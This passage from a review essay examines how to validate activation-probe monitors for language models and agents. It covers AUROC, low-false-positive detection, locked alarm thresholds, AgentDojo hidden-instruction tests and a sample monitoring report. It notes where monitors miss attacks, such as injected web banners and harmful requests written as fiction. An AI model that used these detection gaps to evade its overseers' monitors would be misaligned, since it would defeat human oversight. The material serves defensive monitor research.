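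The seeds released with MTK show why it matters how developers choose a setting. Ranked by average AUROC over the attack families, the released seed came second of 50 for Llama-2 and first for each of the other three models. If the developers had picked the four seeds independently at random, the chance of ranking at least that high would be about one in three million. Tehabsim and colleagues do not infer why the developers chose these seeds. The seed also selected the attack prompts, so some of the advantage could come from easier tests. Whatever the reason, the released configuration is a poor guide to the performance an operator would get from a new reference set.

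Selection can also work against the method a study proposes. Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with two language models that read the reasoning. They tried up to four answer formats for each model and reported the one with the highest average TPR in the tests. This makes the language models look slightly better than they should, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the new detector beat them.

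The usual defence is to fix the choices before testing. The analyst selects the layer, pooling rule, regularisation and seed on validation data, writes down the budget and the rule for T, and then uses the test set only once. Gao adds that the analyst can't rescue a failed claim by renaming what the monitor was supposed to predict. When his test of hidden instructions produced 38 harmful cases instead of the required 40, he kept the requirement and labelled the evidence insufficient.

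Locking also preserves mistakes. The looser comparison mentioned earlier raises an alarm when a score equals T, and Gao corrected it only after the test. He disclosed the change and checked that every alarm decision stayed the same. If any decision had changed, reporting both versions would have let readers judge the difference.

Shire and Kim likewise label each result as registered in advance or descriptive. The dated entry came before the recorded run for 83 of the 88 registered predictions behind their claims. Readers have to take most of this on trust, because the private repository's server log is available only on request.

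Registration also can't constrain choices made before it began. No written rule survives for how the researchers selected their first group of updates, where large changes in the FPR were much more common than in the second. They chose the second group by a rule registered before they had any evaluation scores. The way they picked the first group may explain part of the difference between the groups, as may the differences in prompt format and kind of update.

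## What must be shown before a monitor is trusted

An analyst who has set every choice before the test must still decide which result would justify relying on the monitor. Many studies report AUROC, which measures ranking. Others require a high TPR at a low FPR. Gao asks for an alarm rule that the developer fixes in advance and tests once on fresh data.

### Good ranking

The main argument for AUROC is that it lets researchers compare monitors whose scores have different scales. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinated answers, uses it for this reason. AUROC also makes good use of scarce data. With 50 harmful and 1,000 benign cases, it compares all 50,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign case, while the TPR at a 1% FPR depends heavily on the ten or so highest benign scores.

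AUROC is a good measure for early development, when researchers want to know whether a layer contains any useful information. Tehabsim and colleagues separate ranking failures from operating-point failures. On Llama-3, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA attacks, little better than chance. This was a ranking failure, so the probe needed better scores rather than a new threshold. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the same attacks but caught almost none at a 5% budget, which is an operating-point failure.

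A high AUROC doesn't show what a probe has learned to detect. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that operates websites, where an attacker might place a banner with instructions for the agent. A probe separated screens with such a banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, in the same font and position. With 20 test runs, they couldn't show that the probe scored malicious banners higher than gibberish ones, so it may have been detecting the presence of a banner rather than malicious instructions.

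For attacks in the page's text or in a tool's output, the probe's AUROC was only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier that used four simple numbers reached 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length between each prompt and its clean copy, which is always positive when an attacker has added text. Operators couldn't use this classifier as a monitor because they have no clean copy, but its score shows that a classifier could pass the test without using the attack's meaning. Li and colleagues would allow the claim that the banner probe separates these clean screens from these attacked ones, but not that it detects malicious content.

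### Good detection at a low false-positive rate

The TPR at a 1% FPR is closer than AUROC to what an operator needs, and the two metrics can rank monitors differently. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues found a higher average AUROC for MTK (0.962) than for the linear probe (0.938), but at a 1% FPR, MTK caught 17.4% of attacks and the probe caught 41.6%.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a TPR at one FPR too noisy, so their study of cheap classifiers averages over a range of low FPRs. Their log-scaled AUROC gives equal weight to equal ratios of FPR:

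log-scaled AUROC = (1/ln(b/a)) · ∫ (TPR(f)/f) df, for f from a to b

Here f is the FPR, a is 0.1% and b is 10%. Dividing by ln(b/a) makes a perfect monitor score 1. A monitor with random outputs scores about 0.02 instead of 0.5.

Partial AUROC, an older alternative, is the unweighted average of the TPR over a range of FPRs, such as 0% to 10%. The table shows how much weight each measure gives to different FPRs and how two invented monitors score on it. Monitor A detects no attacks at FPRs below 1% and all attacks from 1% upwards. Monitor B detects 60% of attacks at any FPR up to 10% and all attacks above that.

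| Measure | Weight on FPR below 1% | Weight on 1% to 10% | Weight above 10% | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Partial AUROC, 0% to 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Log-scaled AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | – | – | – | 100% | 60% |

Only the log-scaled measure ranks monitor B above A. An operator with a 2% budget should still choose A, but an operator with a 0.5% budget would catch nothing with it. The TPR at 1% doesn't show this, because it would drop from 100% to zero if T were slightly higher.

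*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports ordinary and log-scaled AUROC for two probes, one that requires several passages to look harmful and one that uses the highest rolling average. On Llama-3.1-8B, their average AUROCs across two sets of biology-related attacks looked similar, at 0.982 and 0.958 respectively, but the log-scaled averages were 0.82 and 0.56.

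Nearly all of that gap came from one test set, in which the harmless conversations were also about biology. The two probes scored 0.68 and 0.20 on that set, but 0.96 and 0.93 when the harmless conversations came from WildChat. A low-FPR measure therefore depends on the choice of harmless cases as much as a threshold does.

The test set also needs many benign prompts. One of the chemistry test sets in He et al. has only 50, so the measured FPR can only change in steps of 2 percentage points. About 65% of the log-scaled FPR range lies below 2%, where the result depends on the single highest benign score.

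These measures are useful for choosing between monitors, but researchers usually calculate them on the same benign cases that determine the FPR, so they don't show whether a threshold would keep its FPR on other data. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS, another public collection of chats. Resetting T to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts increased the number of test requests that got past a linear probe from 270 to 326 out of 344.

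### A locked alarm rule

The best argument for a locked alarm rule is that testing it shows whether the threshold works on new data. The developer fixes the probe, the pooling method, the alarm unit and T before the test. The developer can run the test only once, so it suits the end of development, when one design remains, rather than a comparison of dozens.

Gao's Operational Validity Contract lists eight things that a developer must declare. The table gives his entries for the test of hidden instructions on AgentDojo.

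| Item | What the developer declares | Entry for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent will carry out the attacker's instruction |
| Observability | What a competing text monitor may read | Everything visible up to the tool result that contains the instruction |
| Identity | What may not appear in more than one data split | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the activations | At the agent's next request to the model |
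| Unit | The thing on which one alarm counts | One case, with ten attempts |
| Comparator | The competing monitor | A classifier using word patterns, tool details and three forecasts from Qwen-14B |
| Calibration | The data and rule for T | The highest safe-attempt score in each separate calibration case, with the Beta bound |
| Cost | Computing, review and lost work | False alarms and detections only |

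The choice of comparator matters because the text and the model together determine the activations. The activations therefore contain no additional information about what will happen, and a text monitor with unlimited skill could do at least as well as any probe. A probe can still beat a real text monitor, which has limited training and computing power, but this doesn't show that the model's text conceals an intention.

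Gao distinguishes three levels of claim:

- **Representation accessibility:** a probe that the developer has finished training ranks unseen cases well, so the activations contain usable information about the target.
- **Restricted predictive value:** the activations also improve on the declared comparator, with a confidence interval for the improvement that lies above zero.
- **Alarm-policy validity:** a locked T also stays within its budget on the test, reaches a minimum TPR that the developer set beforehand, and does so on enough cases. The developer must also say what the errors cost.

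A program checks the conditions in this order and assigns the strongest claim that the results support.

### Gao's four tests

The targets were whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction, and whether a web agent working in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, will fail its task. Gao planned the two agent tests in advance and analysed the other two after earlier results on the same data were known.

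The joint monitors in the next table combine activations with the text comparator. The AgentDojo figures are for whole cases, except the AUROC of the probe that averages activations, which is for single attempts.

| Target and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: FPR, TPR | 10% budget: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3%, 37.8% | 5.0%, 66.6% |
| High stakes, joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
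| Refusal, text | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61.3% | 11.8%, 74.1% |
| Refusal, joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| Hidden instruction, text | 0.786 | 2.7%, 5.3% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| Hidden instruction, final-token probe | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| Hidden instruction, averaging probe | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
| Web-agent failure, probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped with high-stakes conversations and refusals. At a 5% budget, the joint monitor's TPR was 26 percentage points higher than the text monitor's for high-stakes conversations (95% interval 15 to 43) and 11 points higher for refusals (8 to 14). At a 10% budget, the gain was 8 points for high-stakes conversations, with an interval that included zero, and 4 points for refusals.

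In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the official training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor had an AUROC of 0.943 and TPRs of 70.7% and 77.4%, so the overlap doesn't explain its performance.

Despite its AUROC of 0.922, the averaging probe detected none of the 38 harmful AgentDojo cases at a 5% false-alarm budget, and the 95% interval for its true-positive rate extends only to about 9%. The final-token probe had a false-alarm rate of 18.7%, above its 10% budget. Its development data had already suggested that activations wouldn't improve on the text monitor, but Gao ran the planned test anyway.

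The web-agent monitor had no threshold because it had only 23 benign calibration cases, so it raised no alarms. Gao records this as an abstention, though software could easily have recorded it as an FPR of zero.

None of the four tests supported the strongest claim. The tests of the high-stakes and refusal monitors supported a claim of restricted predictive value, and the tests of the two agent monitors supported only the weaker claim of representation accessibility.

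### Which failures more data can cure

The web agent had too few calibration cases, which more data can cure, provided that the new cases are new kinds of task.

More calibration data helps little when harmful and benign scores overlap near T. The refusal monitor had 372 benign calibration cases, enough for both budgets, yet it missed more than a quarter of refusals at the 5% budget. A larger set would let the operator place T closer to the true 95th percentile of benign scores, but refusals that score below it would still go undetected. The developer needs a score that separates harmful from benign cases better, which might come from more training data, another layer or a different training objective.

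As an example of the last option, Gao trained a refusal probe to maximise partial AUROC over FPRs from 0% to 10%. Its full AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 vs. 0.934), but at a 10% FPR budget it had a higher TPR (81.1% vs. 77.8%) and a lower FPR (6.7% vs. 8.7%). A developer choosing by full AUROC would have picked the original probe, which missed more refusals and raised more false alarms at that budget.

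This result was exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. The example shows that AUROC and useful detection can move in opposite directions, but it isn't good evidence for training probes this way.

On AgentDojo, the calibration cases probably differed from the test cases, so adding more calibration cases of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. The operator needs benign cases from the traffic that the monitor will face.

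### Is the standard too strict?

Small samples are a weakness of the audit. AgentDojo had two fewer harmful cases than planned, and the web-agent test had 28 benign cases instead of 29. These shortfalls hardly affect the main findings. The 95% interval for the 18.7% FPR runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, which excludes the 10% budget. The small samples matter more for comparisons between monitors that rest on one or two detections out of 38.

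Both agent tests also used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, and each main probe used one layer and one pooling rule. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did much better on larger agents, although that comparison counted steps instead of tasks. Gao accepts that his results don't show how often activation monitors fail, but one clear case is enough to show that a monitor with a high AUROC can still fail.

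Gao chose the 80% minimum TPR himself and describes it as a rule for this project. With a minimum of 60%, the joint monitors for high stakes and refusals would have met both the detection and false-alarm requirements. They still wouldn't have qualified for the strongest claim, because Gao hadn't specified a minimum test size for them in advance. An operator who could accept missing a third of cases should look at the measured rates and give the overall verdict less weight.

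Cost is one of the audit's eight items, and Gao found that reading the activations added no measurable delay to a single request. But he didn't measure the consequences of errors, such as reviewers' time or the harm from stopping a legitimate task, so he says his results can't establish whether any of the monitors is worth deploying.

A more serious objection is that these rules could exclude a probe that would be useful as a first filter because it takes little compute. The strongest claim requires the activations to improve on the text comparator. A probe that only matched a text monitor using much more compute would fail this condition, though many operators would prefer the probe. Gao didn't match the compute used by his comparators, and he acknowledges that a low-compute probe with no advantage in prediction may still be useful in a cascade. For that purpose, it seems fairer to compare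 the probe with a text monitor that uses similar compute.

A filter can work with less calibration data because its budget can be looser, as in the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built. The 23 web-agent cases were too few for a 10% budget but would have been enough for a 15% budget.

It makes sense to allow a first filter more false alarms but require a higher TPR, because the second stage never receives the attacks that the filter passes as harmless. A filter with a TPR of 80% therefore limits the whole system's TPR to 80%.

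### A model report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that developers report the source of the calibration data, the realised FPR on realistic traffic and the TPR for each kind of attack. Gao adds the alarm unit and a locked threshold rule to this list. The example report below is for an invented probe that monitors a company's coding agent for help with cyberattacks. An alarm pauses the task until someone reviews it. Ranges after measured rates are 95% intervals.

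| Line | Entry | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Target and timing | Help with a cyberattack; score checked before every tool call | The probe predicts something else, or the alarm comes too late |
| Alarm unit | One task, scored by its highest ten-token average | False alarms accumulate over many steps |
| Calibration set | 3,000 benign tasks from live traffic, 1–14 September, one per customer; reviewers read the 60 highest and removed four attacks | Curated prompts, repeated tasks or unnoticed attacks distort T |
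| Threshold rule | 1% budget at 95% confidence; T = 3.42, with 20 calibration tasks above it; locked on 15 September | The data can't support T, or the developer changed it after the test |
| Realised FPR | 41 of 5,000 new benign tasks, 16–22 September: 0.82% (0.59% to 1.11%) | New traffic differs from the calibration set |
| FPR on long tasks | 9 of 250: 3.6% (1.7% to 6.7%) | One group of users gets most of the false alarms |
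| TPR by attack type, 200 tasks each | Direct requests 89% (84% to 93%); requests inside long code files 62% (55% to 69%); requests written as fiction 23% (17% to 29%) | A good average conceals a type of attack that the monitor misses |
| Ranking | AUROC 0.95; log-scaled AUROC 0.60 | The ranking is good overall but poor at low FPRs |
| Comparators | Text monitor of similar cost, same rule: 85%, 70% and 21% for the three attack types; task length alone: AUROC 0.56 | The probe adds nothing, or mainly detects length |
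| Sensitivity to the calibration sample | FPR 0.4% to 1.1% over 1,000 new splits | The result came from a lucky split |
| Sensitivity to the budget | TPR for fiction 15% at a 0.5% budget and 34% at 2% | A small change in T greatly changes detection |
| Sensitivity to the training sample | TPR for fiction 9% to 41% over 20 samples | The result depends on a few training examples |
| Review cost | 41 false alarms a week at 15 minutes each, about ten hours | Reviewers can't keep up |
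| Recalibrate after | A new model version, system prompt, tool or language; a weekly alarm share below 0.5% or above 1.2% | T no longer fits, including when it has become too high and alarms disappear |

The developer could reasonably use this monitor against direct requests. The test hasn't quite shown that the FPR is at most 1%, because the interval extends to 1.11%. If the measured rate stayed at 0.82%, testing on about 12,000 benign tasks would bring the upper end of the interval down to 1%.

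Doubling the budget would still leave about two-thirds of requests written as fiction undetected. The wide range across training samples also suggests that the probe hasn't learned this kind of attack reliably. The developer should retrain the probe or add another monitor before claiming to cover such requests. The text monitor in the comparison wouldn't be enough, since it caught only 21% of them.

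The true positive rates (TPRs) measure the share of attack tasks the monitor flags, which can differ from how much harm it prevents. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. The attack tasks in the report are also fixed examples, so the developer would need separate tests in which people try to defeat the monitor.
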